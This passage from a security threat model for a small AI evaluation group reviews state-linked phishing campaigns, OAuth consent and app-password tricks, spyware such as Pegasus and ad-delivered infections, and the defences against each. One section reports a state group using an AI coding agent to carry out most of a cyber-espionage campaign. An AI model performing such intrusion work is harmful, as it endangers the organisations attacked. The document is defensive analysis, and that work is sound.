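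TA415 changed its targets within a year. In September 2024 it was attacking aerospace, chemical, insurance and manufacturing firms. By July 2025 it was pursuing trade experts, while the US and China were negotiating over trade. SentinelOne similarly concluded from the I-Soon files that a contractor's past targets are a poor guide to its future ones. If AI became the subject of the next tense negotiation, people who test American models would be obvious targets for phishing emails.

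Neither campaign targeted an independent evaluator, as far as Proofpoint's accounts show. But they are evidence that state-linked hackers will put effort into pursuing small numbers of AI and policy experts, and that they can attempt this with cheap tools.

### Security levels and what a small group can resist

RAND matched its attacker tiers with five security levels. An organisation at level 3 should probably be able to stop an OC3 operation, and the same pattern holds at higher levels, except that RAND calls success only plausible at level 5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built on these levels to create a second set for research knowledge. The requirements in the table below come from both studies, and the last column is a judgment about a group like Fernhill.

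| Level | Examples of what it demands | Within reach of twelve people? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, basic security training | Yes |
| 2 | Hardware security keys, encrypted disks, exit procedures for leavers, outside security reviews, qualified staff always available | Mostly |
| 3 | No personal devices for AI research, screening of new staff, monitoring for insider theft, attacks by elite outside testers | In part |
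| 4 | Networks cut off from the internet, soundproof rooms, strict travel rules | No |
| 5 | Security-cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site | No |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the first two levels ordinary good practice that imposes little burden. That may be true for a developer with a security department, but their level 2 includes everything in the earlier study's level 2, which requires qualified security staff to be available at all times. Fernhill has half of one engineer's time. It could pay an outside company to watch its systems overnight, but the company would need some access to them, which would give attackers another way in.

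A small group can adopt some security measures from above its overall level. METR's FIDO2-only login matches a measure that the RAND benchmark introduces at level 2, and its information barriers resemble a level 3 control. Being selective makes sense because the higher levels also cover things an evaluator may not have, such as large servers full of model weights.

Fernhill can expect to stop OC1 attacks and most OC2 attacks. It can make an OC3 operation slower and more expensive, but a syndicate that spent months on it would probably get in. Fernhill cannot realistically stop a determined OC4 operation on its own, and its threat model should record that as an accepted risk. To reduce the risk from the top tiers, it can hold less material that they would want.

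Basic security still matters despite this limit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found several routes that their experts thought feasible for attackers at every tier, including OC1: exposed credentials, wrongly configured systems, former employees, deception of staff and tampered software components. These succeed mainly because the defender has made a mistake. METR's stolen key and its exposed database in 2026 are both examples, and neither loss required a skilled attacker. An OC4 agency would probably start with the same routes, since it has no reason to use a rare and expensive technique on an organisation that has left a key on a public server.

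### What AI-automated attacks change

All the estimates so far are based on the assumption that hacking takes skilled people's time. That assumption weakened in September 2025, when Anthropic detected a campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The AI also made mistakes, such as inventing login details or presenting public information as secret.

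If people do only 10 to 20% of the work and AI does the rest, the $5,000 attempt in the earlier calculation costs the contractor about $500 to $1,000 in staff time. Attacking an inbox worth $10,000 then breaks even if one attempt in ten or twenty succeeds, rather than one in two. These figures are rough, because a share of the work is not the same as a share of the cost, and running the AI also costs money. But the lower cost matters for small groups, many of which have relied, knowingly or not, on being too minor to be worth a skilled person's week.

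By autumn 2026, Switzerland had confirmed its first five cyberattacks that used AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and victims are more likely to notice and report an attack that worked. Google described an attack that ran without people, and found that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026).

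An intruder who sets off alerts is easier to stop if someone is watching the alerts. In December Microsoft described an AI-assisted attack on an internet provider in which the intruder planted remote-control programs on three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026). If that happened at Fernhill on a Saturday night, the engineer would read the alert on Sunday at the earliest. For a group without a night shift, an alarm is useful mainly if it also triggers an automatic response, such as disabling the affected account until a person has looked at it.

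Automation weakens some defences more than others. AI can write more convincing phishing emails and check far more servers for known flaws, which makes prompt updates more urgent than before. But a hardware security key still won't work on a fake login page, however convincing the page is. Fernhill should therefore prefer defences that work however fast an attack moves over those that depend on somebody noticing in time.

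### Lack of interest or lack of detection

None of the cases above is a state break-in at an independent evaluator, so Fernhill's director might fairly ask why she should spend money defending against one. Governments that want a developer's secrets can attack the developer, which has far more of them, and evaluators publish much of what they learn. She might also expect that if spies were interested in evaluators, somebody would have caught them by now.

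Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most such intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Attacks by contractors, who are less careful, can also take a long time to become public. Employees of the contractor I-Soon allegedly copied the emails of a New York newspaper's chief editor in May 2017, and prosecutors announced the charges almost eight years later. Much of what the public knows about I-Soon came from a leak by an unknown person rather than from victims who noticed a break-in.

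How much the director can infer from hearing of no break-ins depends on how often they become public. Suppose she starts with a 30% belief that some state has broken into at least one evaluator. If one in ten such break-ins became public, hearing of none should lower her estimate only to about 28%. If half became public, it should fall to about 18%. The starting figure is invented, but unless most break-ins become public, hearing of none should not move her from "quite possible" to "negligible".

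Evaluators are probably worse than average at detecting intruders. METR took three weeks to cut off the thieves who had its key, and a quiet intruder who only read email would have been harder to spot. An evaluator that did find one might tell only the affected developer.

Lack of interest may still explain part of the silence, especially before 2026, when evaluators had shorter and more limited access and an agency could reasonably have decided that developers were better targets. That explanation gets weaker with each embedded team a developer announces. It was also always a poor basis for planning, given how quickly TA415 moved from chemical companies to trade scholars.

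The director should treat the two kinds of state attacker differently in her plan. Fernhill should expect a contractor's phishing email, because sending one takes few resources and similar people have already received one. A patient OC4 operation is possible but much less likely in any given year, and no budget Fernhill could raise would reliably stop it.

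## Protecting email and shared accounts against impersonation and phishing

Fernhill should expect a phishing email from a contractor, probably aimed at a researcher's login, which gives access to the shared documents and is at the top of Fernhill's list. Hackers have sent such messages to journalists, activists and charities since at least 2008. Investigators have reconstructed several campaigns in enough detail to tell which defences would have stopped them.

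### Fake reporters and a fake whistleblower

In April 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published *China Targets*, an exposé of how Beijing pursues its critics abroad. Over the following year, hackers attacked and impersonated ICIJ's reporters. In *Tall Tales*, Brown, Scott and colleagues (2026) traced the hackers' messages to two groups, which they named GLITTER CARP and SEQUIN CARP. The researchers work with Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto unit that investigates digital attacks on civil society.

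In a nine-month campaign to steal passwords, GLITTER CARP used more than a hundred web domains to target dozens of people, including Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists. The investigation began with Mehmet Tohti, a Uyghur-Canadian activist. In April 2025 he received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from a well-known Uyghur film director, who asked for his personal email address. An email then invited him to preview a documentary. Tohti confirmed that the film company named in the link existed, then clicked. When the page asked for his Google password, he closed it. He later received a Google security alert in Traditional Chinese, which he does not read, and contacted the researchers.

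The other lures described in Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* also suited their recipients. A leader of the World Uyghur Congress received an event invitation from someone posing as a European regional politician who had supported the Uyghur cause. Carmen Lau, a Hong Kong activist exiled in Britain, received at least 13 phishing emails at her personal address in one month. The attackers put a hidden image in many of their emails so they could see when somebody opened the message.

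In May 2025, someone claiming to be Yi-Shan Chen, a respected Taiwanese editor, asked to interview Kuochun Hung, chief operating officer of the Taiwanese media outlet Watchout, for ICIJ. Hung soon realised that the sender was an impostor. He told ICIJ that the questions were too basic for a senior journalist. The sender had also written Chen's name in English and used an address without ICIJ's domain. Hung played along on the messaging app LINE, where the impostor sent a link to a supposed list of questions and reminded him how much information security matters to journalists. The messages came mostly in office hours, and one link ended in a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT. In December the impostor offered him a new Samsung phone, which never arrived.

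SEQUIN CARP put its effort into a believable cover story. On 20 June 2025 Scilla Alecci, who coordinated *China Targets*, received an email at her personal address from someone claiming to be Bai Bin, a former judicial assistant at a Beijing court. The sender offered documents to prove the embezzlement charges against him were false. A Chinese news outlet had reported on the case about two weeks earlier, and an X account in Bai's name had recently posted the same defence. Citizen Lab thinks the attackers probably took over a real man's story and ran the X account themselves.

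The link to the documents led to a genuine Google page. If Alecci had clicked "allow", an outside app could have read, sent and deleted all her mail. But the name on the email account belonged to somebody else and changed during the exchange, and the prose was stiff and seemed AI-written. She did not click, but kept "Bai" talking for more than a dozen emails and repeatedly asked for another way to see the files. He said he was frustrated and, in July, sent another link that used the same trick. A different "whistleblower" tried it on her in September.

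The researchers are highly confident that both groups acted for the Chinese government, and moderately confident that both were contractors. SEQUIN CARP never switched technique, which suggests a tight budget. GLITTER CARP's targets ranged from exiled activists to Taiwan's chip industry, which suggests several customers. China's embassy in Washington told ICIJ that the country opposes all cyberattacks. In July 2026 Taiwanese investigators also blamed Beijing. ICIJ reported that they found two executives had leased LINE accounts to a mainland firm for about $161 each.

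Even the failed attacks did damage. Tohti told The Record, in *China-linked hackers led phishing campaigns targeting journalists and activists, researchers say*, that he now has his devices checked every month. Other advocates have pulled back from working with his organisation because they fear becoming targets.

### Attacks with fewer mistakes

An evaluator should not rely on spotting errors like these. Public reports probably make attackers look clumsier than they are, because the people who notice something odd are the ones who call an investigator.

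Keir Giles, a British expert on the Russian military, had few warning signs when "Claudie S. Weber" of the US State Department invited him to a consultation on 22 May 2025. Such invitations were normal for him. She wrote from a Gmail account but copied in four addresses at the department, including one in her own name. Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak (2025), in *Same Sea, New Phish*, found no evidence that she exists. They believe the attackers knew that the department's mail server sends no error message when an address doesn't exist.

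Giles could not make the proposed date, and Weber did not press him. She suggested that he register for the department's guest platform anyway, for future meetings. Over more than ten exchanges, she sent him an official-looking guide to creating app-specific passwords and helped him when he got stuck. These passwords let older mail programs into an account without the second login step. He sent her several, which gave the attackers full access to his email. Giles did not notice the attack. Google detected it, locked his accounts and blamed a Russian state-backed group.

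Google investigators Roncone and Shields (2025) reported in *What's in an ASP?* that the group came back within weeks, writing from new addresses to people who had answered the first time. It also sent calendar invitations that mixed real Zoom and Google Meet links with a link that would authorise an attacker's app. In another campaign, it asked people to link an attacker's device to their Microsoft accounts.

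Hired hackers used a similar range of methods against two Egyptian journalists and a Lebanese one, in cases that three organisations published in April 2026. Mostafa Al-A'sar, an Egyptian in exile, typed his password into a fake Apple page but stopped when a login notification showed a distant location in Egypt, according to Access Now, a digital rights group whose helpline he had contacted. In January 2024 a recruiter called "Haifa Kareem", who had discussed a job with him on LinkedIn, sent him a link to a Zoom call. The link led to a request to authorise an outside app, The Hacker News (2026) reported, but this attempt also failed.

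A Lebanese journalist lost an Apple account to phishing on 19 May 2025. *Rotten Apple* (2026), by SMEX, a digital rights nonprofit in the region, describes how a message posing as an Apple alert led the journalist to a fake login page. The attackers then attached a virtual iPhone to the account so that they would keep receiving its data. The journalist removed it and changed the password, but the attackers tried again on WhatsApp two days later. SMEX's investigators opened the new links on an isolated computer and entered login details themselves. The attackers' page accepted the correct code 18 seconds after it accepted the correct password, so a one-time code that expires after 30 seconds offers little protection against this kind of attack.

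Lookout, a mobile security company, linked the attackers to Bitter, a group that researchers suspect of working in the Indian government's interests. Nobody has established who paid the attackers. A technologist at SMEX told CPJ (*Egyptian, Lebanese journalists targeted in cyber attacks*, 2026) that hiring through intermediaries is cheap and makes the customer harder to trace.

### What persistent attackers do

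Private interests also hire hackers. Citizen Lab's *Dark Basin* (2020) exposed a group that had sent phishing emails to American nonprofits campaigning on climate change and net neutrality. Citizen Lab linked the group with high confidence to BellTroX, an Indian company, and found 27,591 web addresses that led to its fake login pages. The group targeted the financial sector most. Its victims included investors betting against the shares of Wirecard, a German payments company, and reporters investigating it. This is probably the closest precedent for an evaluator whose findings could move a developer's share price. Citizen Lab could not establish who the clients were. In September 2026 US lawmakers were still asking for sanctions on BellTroX, according to Citizen Lab's *Group of Bipartisan Lawmakers Ask US Government to Ban Several Hack-for-Hire Firms* (2026).

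Dark Basin sent some of its most valued targets more than a hundred phishing attempts each. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The 1% figure is invented, but the arithmetic shows that training alone will not protect a group whose email an attacker is determined to read, because even careful people eventually make a mistake.

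The climate campaigners received more phishing around key events, for example shortly before New York City sued ExxonMobil. An evaluator could reasonably expect more phishing in the weeks before a model's release or a critical report. Dark Basin also posed as the campaigners' colleagues and lawyers, and wrote to their relatives, including at least one child. In at least one case it used a stolen internal email as bait for other people.

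Information Warfare Monitor's *Tracking GhostNet* (2009) described a spying network of at least 1,295 infected computers in 103 countries, including machines in the Dalai Lama's private office. The attackers emailed infected attachments on topics that suited each recipient. They could then take contacts and genuine documents from an infected computer and use them to write to its owner's acquaintances. Evaluators often write to one another, so an attacker who broke into one could send a convincing email to another, perhaps with a real draft attached.

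### Which defence stops which attack

A hardware security key creates a separate login secret for each website and ties it to that site's address. When a user reaches a fake page, the browser gives the key the fake address, for which the key has no secret, so the login fails even if the user is fooled. A one-time code is not tied to an address, so a user can type it into a fake page and an attacker can pass it on to the real one.

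This protection covers only one of the methods in these cases.

| What the attacker wants the victim to do | Cases | Does a hardware key stop it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type a password and code into a fake login page | GLITTER CARP, Dark Basin, the Lebanese journalist | Yes, if the account accepts nothing weaker | Typing the service's address by hand |
| Authorise an outside app on a genuine page | SEQUIN CARP, "Haifa Kareem" | No | Blocking apps that the organisation has not approved |
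| Create and send an app-specific password | Giles | No | Switching such passwords off |
| Link the attacker's device to the account | Microsoft users in 2025 | No | Switching that login method off, checking device lists |
| Open a file that installs a program | GhostNet, TA415's attacks on think tanks | No | Prompt updates, viewing strangers' files in the browser |

In OAuth consent phishing, an attacker tricks someone into authorising a malicious app. Google or Microsoft then gives the app a token that lets the attacker read that person's mail without setting off a login alert.

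The technique dates back to at least 2019, when Amnesty International's *Phishing attacks using third-party applications against Egyptian civil society organizations* described a fake Google warning that urged recipients to install a "Secure Email" update, which was actually a third-party app requesting access to their accounts. GLITTER CARP's hundred domains suggest that password phishing continues, although Scott-Railton told CyberScoop in 2025 that the days of simply tricking people out of a password were over. But attackers do move to tokens and app passwords when stronger login protections block them.

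Citizen Lab recommends that people learn to recognise consent screens and refuse apps they did not seek out, which is sensible advice for someone with a personal account and no administrator. An organisation can go further because, as Access Now points out, its Google Workspace or Microsoft 365 administrator can restrict outside apps or require approval for each one. If Fernhill requires approval, a tired researcher who clicks "allow" sends a request to its engineer instead of giving the attacker access.

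Regular audits catch apps that limit misses, such as those staff authorised before it existed. The engineer lists every outside app with access to a work account and revokes any that nobody recognises, starting with those that can read all mail. An attacker who gets in on a random day keeps access for 45 days on average if she audits every 90 days, and for about 15 if she audits monthly. Blocking unapproved apps matters more, because an audit cannot recover mail the attacker has already copied. But without any check, an intruder may stay indefinitely. Human Rights Watch investigated a phishing campaign that had reached one of its own staff in October 2022. The attackers entered other victims' accounts almost immediately and stayed until researchers told the owners.

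### The evidence for hardware keys

There is little public data on how well security keys work. The most quoted figure comes from Google, which gave keys to all of its more than 85,000 staff in 2018 and has since reported no successful phishing, according to WorkOS, a company that sells login software. Google's own count would omit any attack it failed to detect, and its large security team may also have contributed to the result.

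In 2022, similar phishing attacks hit two technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare, and only Cloudflare prevented a full break-in. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the security key standard, credits the keys that Cloudflare used across the company. The Alliance has an interest in saying so, and two companies are a tiny sample, but the explanation fits the way the keys work.

Few studies have looked at how people use security keys in ordinary workplaces, as Lassak, Lindemann and Kowalewski (2025) note in *From TOTPs to Security Keys*. They followed staff at a mid-sized IT company for five weeks to see how they got on with the keys, but five weeks at one firm was too little to measure how many attacks the keys prevent.

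The technical argument is therefore stronger than the statistics, and it is enough to justify buying 24 keys for a staff of twelve.

### The same lures at an evaluator

Most of these lures would need little rewriting for Fernhill. A fake journalist could ask the policy specialist to comment on a forthcoming report and put the questions behind a login page, as the impostor did with Hung. A fake conference could invite the director to speak and ask her to register on a guest platform, as Weber did with Giles. Hiring poses a different problem, because somebody has to open files from applicants they don't know.

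A fake funder would probably write to the operations manager, who handles shared budgets and reporting forms and may hesitate to annoy a donor. ICIJ's reporters also received LinkedIn messages and letters from consulting firms that offered to pay for articles on trade and defence. Western intelligence agencies have linked similar firms to Chinese military intelligence.

The most dangerous impostor would pose as somebody at a developer. Evaluators routinely register on new developer platforms and receive new logins, so an email saying that a model's test access has moved would not seem unusual. An attacker could also adapt SEQUIN CARP's whistleblower persona and pose as a worried employee offering supposed evidence that a developer hid a test result. A researcher who cares about safety would want to read it, and might keep the exchange quiet to protect the source.

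Attackers could also impersonate Fernhill. Brown told ICIJ that the people impersonating its reporters probably wanted to learn whom the reporters were talking to. Someone posing as a Fernhill researcher could seek the same kind of information from a developer's employees. Fernhill can publish its one genuine email domain and an address for reporting impostors, as ICIJ does.

### Checking through a second channel

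Fernhill's routine should start from what a message asks for, because Giles's messages gave him little reason for suspicion. Any request to log in, approve an app, create or send a code, change a setting, open an unexpected file or move to a personal account triggers it:

1. Leave the links and attachments alone. If the request seems to concern an existing account, type the service's address by hand and look there.
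2. Find the sender's contact details somewhere other than the message, such as Fernhill's own contact list or the organisation's main switchboard.
3. Call, or write through a different service, and ask whether the person sent this particular request.
4. If nobody can confirm it, offer a route that Fernhill controls, such as its own upload page. A genuine contact loses a day at most.
5. Tell the engineer, including when a link has already been clicked.

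The second step matters most because attackers will supply a second channel themselves. When a staff member at the Uyghur Human Rights Project received a Signal message from a supposed ICIJ reporter and asked for an email as verification, the attackers sent one. Tohti confirmed that a film company existed, but this showed only that the attackers had picked a real name. The officials copied in on Giles's emails probably did not exist, and a mainland Chinese firm could lease LINE accounts for about $161 each.

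The call also has to reach the person, because an attacker may control a colleague's computer, as happened to GhostNet's victims. Fernhill can prepare for this with developers at the start of each project by exchanging the names and phone numbers of two people and agreeing that neither side will announce a new login page by email alone. If a supposed whistleblower has no employer who can safely be called, Fernhill should skip the call and offer only its own upload page.

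A quick response matters when someone has clicked a malicious link. SMEX began investigating the Lebanese case about a week after the break-in, and by then the link was dead, which limited what the investigators could learn. The engineer should change the password and revoke unfamiliar apps, app passwords, devices and open sessions. A researcher who expects a reprimand will delay reporting a click, so the director should say in advance that nobody will be reprimanded.

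### Set-up, upkeep and how each defence lapses

The times below are rough estimates for Fernhill's twelve people.

| Defence | Set-up | Upkeep | How it usually lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys as the only second step | Two days to issue two keys each and remove codes | An hour for each new employee or lost key | Someone loses a key and gets text-message codes "until Monday" |
| Approval for outside apps | Half a day to list existing apps and block the rest | Minutes for each request | The engineer is on holiday and a colleague switches the rule off |
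| Audit of app permissions and devices | Two hours | Half an hour a month | Several audits find nothing, and people stop doing them |
| App passwords and device linking switched off | An hour, plus replacing any program that needs them | A check after changes to the email system | One old mail program or office scanner gets an exception |
| Google's Advanced Protection on personal accounts | Half an hour each | Almost none | Staff forget an older account that still receives mail |
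| Second-channel check | An afternoon to build the contact list | An update when contacts change | People skip it for senior colleagues and close deadlines |

Account recovery needs the most thought, since an attacker who cannot get past a security key can pose as an employee who has lost one. Fernhill should replace lost keys only in person or on a video call with two colleagues who know the employee, and each employee should keep a spare at home. The engineer also has to check where password resets go. If a work account sends them to a researcher's old Gmail address, the work account is only as safe as the Gmail account.

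Exceptions accumulate around unusual people and services, such as a board member who logs in twice a year, a contractor hired for a month, or a press mailbox whose password five people know. Each member of staff can open the press mailbox through their own account and key, so it needs no shared password. Some services that Fernhill relies on, perhaps including its website host, may not accept keys. Fernhill can put these behind a central login that does, as METR has done for most of its services, or switch to another provider. Any remaining exception should have a named owner and an end date.

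Personal accounts are harder to protect because Fernhill does not administer them. GLITTER CARP wrote to Lau's personal address, SEQUIN CARP wrote to Alecci's, and Weber asked Giles for screenshots from both his work and personal accounts. Google has been phasing out app-specific passwords for workplace accounts but still lets ordinary Gmail users create them. According to Roncone and Shields, these passwords are blocked by Advanced Protection, Google's free programme for people at high risk. Fernhill can give staff paid time to enrol and let them use their work keys at home. It can also offer keys to partners and older children, because Dark Basin wrote to targets' family members.

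Fernhill cannot reasonably inspect anyone's private email, so it should keep its own material out of personal accounts by banning automatic forwarding, drafts sent home and documents shared with personal addresses. An attacker who takes over a researcher's Gmail should then find nothing about the pathogen, although they will still learn a good deal about the researcher.

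## Protecting phones against state spyware

Hardware keys and app approval keep outsiders from logging in to a researcher's accounts, but they don't protect against spyware on her phone, which has access to whatever she sees after she has logged in. Amnesty International calls the most powerful spyware "highly invasive", meaning it can access all the data on a device. Pegasus, the best-known product of the Israeli company NSO Group, is highly invasive. According to Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026), a Pegasus operator can do anything the phone's user can do, and can also secretly turn on the microphone and camera.

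Encrypted messaging does not protect against spyware on a phone. Signal and WhatsApp encrypt a message on the sender's phone and decrypt it on the recipient's, so anyone who intercepts it in transit cannot read it, but spyware on the recipient's phone can copy the decrypted text. An infected phone also exposes everyone its owner talks to. Spyware on a Fernhill researcher's phone, for example, could copy messages from a developer's employee whose own phone is clean. Setting messages to delete themselves after a week reduces the loss, because spyware can copy only what is on the phone when it arrives and whatever comes later.

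Fernhill gives a login the same harm score as the most sensitive item it opens, and should score phones the same way. A phone that can open the pathogen finding therefore scores 9. Spyware on a phone with no work files can still use the microphone to record people discussing findings over lunch.

### From Pegasus to Graphite

Citizen Lab and Lookout first documented Pegasus in 2016, after Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages containing a link. Tapping it would have infected his iPhone, but he sent the messages to Citizen Lab instead. By 2020 at the latest, Pegasus could infect a phone without a tap, according to Apfelpatient, a website about Apple products. That year, hackers broke into 36 devices belonging to Al Jazeera journalists through iMessage, Apple's messaging service. CyberScoop's *Zero-click iPhone exploit, NSO Group spyware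 used to target Mideast journalists* reported that the hackers probably worked for the Saudi and Emirati governments.

The scale became clearer in July 2021, when a group of news organisations published stories based on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. The reporters believed NSO's customers had picked these numbers because their owners were of interest to them, which NSO denied. A number's presence on the list did not prove that anyone had attacked the phone. Amnesty International examined 67 of the phones and found traces of Pegasus, or of an attempt to install it, on 37.

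In January 2025 WhatsApp warned around 90 users that they had been targeted with Graphite, spyware made by the Israeli company Paragon. They included Francesco Cancellato, who edits the Italian news site Fanpage, and the founders of a small Italian charity that rescues migrants at sea. Citizen Lab later confirmed Graphite on the iPhones of two journalists, one of them Cancellato's colleague. An Italian parliamentary committee concluded that the intelligence services had lawfully monitored the charity's founders, but found no evidence that the services had targeted Cancellato. Nobody has publicly established who did. The case matters for evaluators because a European democracy used this kind of tool on a nonprofit of about their size.

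Predator, spyware sold by a group of companies called Intellexa, has usually needed its victim to open a link. Recorded Future's *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web* says that Predator's operations continue despite US sanctions. It also mentions an operator linked to Vietnam that reportedly targeted EU officials and members of the European Parliament. A researcher in London or Berkeley could therefore be targeted by a government she has never dealt with.

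Spyware companies depend on zero-days, flaws that the phone's maker does not yet know about. Malwarebytes' *Leaks show Intellexa burning zero-days to keep Predator spyware running* estimates that a reliable attack on Google's Chrome browser costs $100,000 to $300,000. In 2019 one broker offered millions for a complete zero-click attack on a phone. At those prices, a government that wanted Fernhill's email would save money by paying a contractor $75,000 or less for an inbox. But a government that already has a spyware contract spends much less to add a target, and it might turn to spyware if phishing failed. The price makes spyware less likely than phishing at Fernhill but does not rule it out.

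### The Serbian infections of 2026

Serbia is a well-documented recent case. In September 2026 the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, identified 14 people targeted with spyware, including a member of parliament and a local government official, according to CyberScoop's *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (2026). Most were active in the student movement that grew after a railway station canopy collapsed in 2024.

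Published counts of the people who received Apple's warnings differ slightly. Citizen Lab writes that there were at least 14. EDRi's *14 students and opposition politicians targeted by spyware in Serbia* lists 12, including one whose phone had Pegasus. The other two of its 14 targets had NoviSpy, a Serbian spyware program for Android phones.

Citizen Lab confirmed the Pegasus case from traces on the student's iPhone. It found signs of infection between December 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that the attackers had used a zero-click attack through iMessage. It could not rule out infections at other times. The student, Jelena Kontić, had asked for anonymity but later told a press conference that she was the first Pegasus victim of 2026. European Western Balkans' *Surveillance scandal in Serbia* (2026) reports that she suspected she was targeted for her work on the movement's campaign in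 villages.

Citizen Lab believes Apple had fixed the flaw by version 18.4.1 of iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.4.1 and iPadOS 18.4.1* (2025) gives the release date as 16 April 2025, more than seven months before the earliest signs of infection. If both dates are right, the student's phone was running old software, and a routine update would have blocked the attack.

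The inference is probably correct but not certain, because Citizen Lab does not publish the phone's iOS version. It also writes that Apple fixed the flaw "subsequently", which would normally mean after the attack, so the version number could be a mistake. Citizen Lab researcher Bill Marczak told CyberScoop that Apple's updates had broken the exploit, but that is consistent with a fix before or after the attack. Everyone should update in either case, but updating on time would have protected this student only if the fix came first.

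The targets also included people who were not activists. Citizen Lab later found with high confidence that Pegasus had infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade, in 2026. Apple also warned a prosecutor who had investigated official corruption.

### Infection through an advertisement

An automated auction usually decides which advertisement appears on a web page or in an app. The auctioneer sends bidders details of the device, including its identifiers, internet address and sometimes location. A buyer can therefore bid only when one particular person opens a page. The winning advertisement can contain code that runs as soon as the advertisement appears. *Lessons Learned From 'AdFection' and What To Do Next* (Budington and Klosowski, 2026) explains that the victim does not have to click anything.

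Researchers had suspected for years that spyware companies were using the online advertising system. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) gave the first technical demonstration. It traced infections at Al Jazeera to Discover-Tech, an Israeli company that presented itself as an ordinary advertising buyer, and to spyware from another Israeli company, Candiru. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops ad vendor it listed since 2020 after 45-device spyware attack*, reports that the researchers had Al Jazeera's network logs, which showed devices contacting Discover-Tech, then a Candiru server that checked them, then one that controlled the spyware. They also recovered a Candiru file from an infected machine. They only inferred that Discover-Tech exists mainly to serve spyware companies.

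Discover-Tech bid on 3.77 billion advertising slots in four months, across almost 200,000 apps and websites. Some of its advertisements appeared on networks belonging to NATO and dozens of government agencies, according to *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* (Smalley, 2026). This does not mean that any device on those networks was infected, and the researchers did not say how many officials' devices the attackers had broken into. Google removed the company in October 2026, as did IAB Europe, a trade body that had listed it as an approved vendor since 2020.

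The infected Al Jazeera devices, of which there were at least 45, were apparently Windows computers (Meineck and Dachwitz, 2026, *Der Trojaner kam per Online-Werbung*), so the case does not prove that an advertisement has infected a phone. Phones may still be at risk, because Discover-Tech's advertisements also ran in iPhone and Android apps. Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified* reports Amnesty International's finding that Intellexa had developed a system called Aladdin to infect phones through advertisements. Scientific American described an earlier tool, Sherlock, that reportedly worked on Windows, Android and iPhones. Fernhill's laptops need protection from malicious advertisements at least as much as its phones do.

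### Phones that officials take away

Spyware sellers try to reach phones remotely, but a police officer holding the phone can use simpler tools. Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells equipment that copies a phone's contents and can sometimes get past its lock. Amnesty International found that someone had used a Cellebrite zero-day exploit against a student activist's phone in Serbia.

Authorities who take a phone may also install spyware on it before returning it. One of the NoviSpy infections of 2026 followed a police interview during which officers took a student's phone. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who heads Amnesty's Security Lab, told CyberScoop that the evidence suggested the authorities were installing the spyware during detention. SHARE found the other infection after a media outlet that favours the ruling party published private messages from the phone.

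In two reports from early 2026, Citizen Lab found that Jordanian authorities had used Cellebrite's products on phones they had taken from activists, and found traces of Cellebrite's tools on the phone of Boniface Mwangi, a Kenyan activist and politician. Police had arrested Mwangi in July 2025, and when they returned his phone, it no longer required his password.

Fernhill's staff are much more likely to meet a border officer than a Kenyan detective. US border officials searched about 47,000 devices in the year to September 2024, among roughly 420 million arrivals, so the chance of a search on a typical trip is about one in 9,000. A researcher with an unusual travel history or visa might face a higher risk. A sensible, cheap precaution is to keep one wiped phone for trips, put only a boarding pass and a few contacts on it, and wipe it again afterwards, so that it holds no work material to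 copy. If officials take any phone out of its owner's sight, she should stop using it and give it to the engineer, even if it seems to work normally.

Staff should also switch phones off completely before reaching a border or police checkpoint. After a restart, a phone keeps most of its data encrypted until somebody enters the passcode, which makes extraction harder. A long passcode also helps, but face or fingerprint unlock weakens this protection because an officer may be able to unlock the phone with its owner's face or finger.

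### How cases come to light

These cases are a poor sample of the attacks that take place, because something had to expose each of them.

| Case | How the attack arrived | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Mansoor, 2016 | Link in a text message | He distrusted the message |
| Al Jazeera, 2020 | iMessage, no tap | A journalist suspected spyware and let Citizen Lab monitor his phone's traffic |
| Italy, 2025 | WhatsApp and iMessage, no tap | Warnings from WhatsApp and Apple |
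| Serbian student, 2026 | iMessage, no tap | A warning from Apple |
| NoviSpy in Serbia, 2026 | Officials apparently had the phones | A seizure and a leak of private messages |
| Al Jazeera, 2026 | Advertisement | The network's own security team |

John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab said after the Serbian findings that a phone's user can discover such an attack only through a notification. People whom no company warned are therefore mostly missing from the record, as are those who ignored a warning or who asked for help and then kept quiet. Android phones keep fewer of the traces investigators need, so iPhones are probably over-represented.

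The last row of the table is an exception because Al Jazeera noticed the intrusion itself. Eldin (2026), a former Al Jazeera journalist, writes in *Israel Was Inside Al Jazeera's Computers* that the broadcaster's security team caught the attack and then called in Citizen Lab. An international broadcaster can afford that team and the network logs it used. Twelve people who work from home and cafés could suffer the same attack and have no logs of it.

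The bias also makes some defences, such as software updates, look better than they are. Once investigators catch an exploit, Apple or Google fixes it, so updates now stop almost every exploit in the public record. The exploits that still work on an updated phone are mostly ones that nobody has caught.

### Weighing the defences

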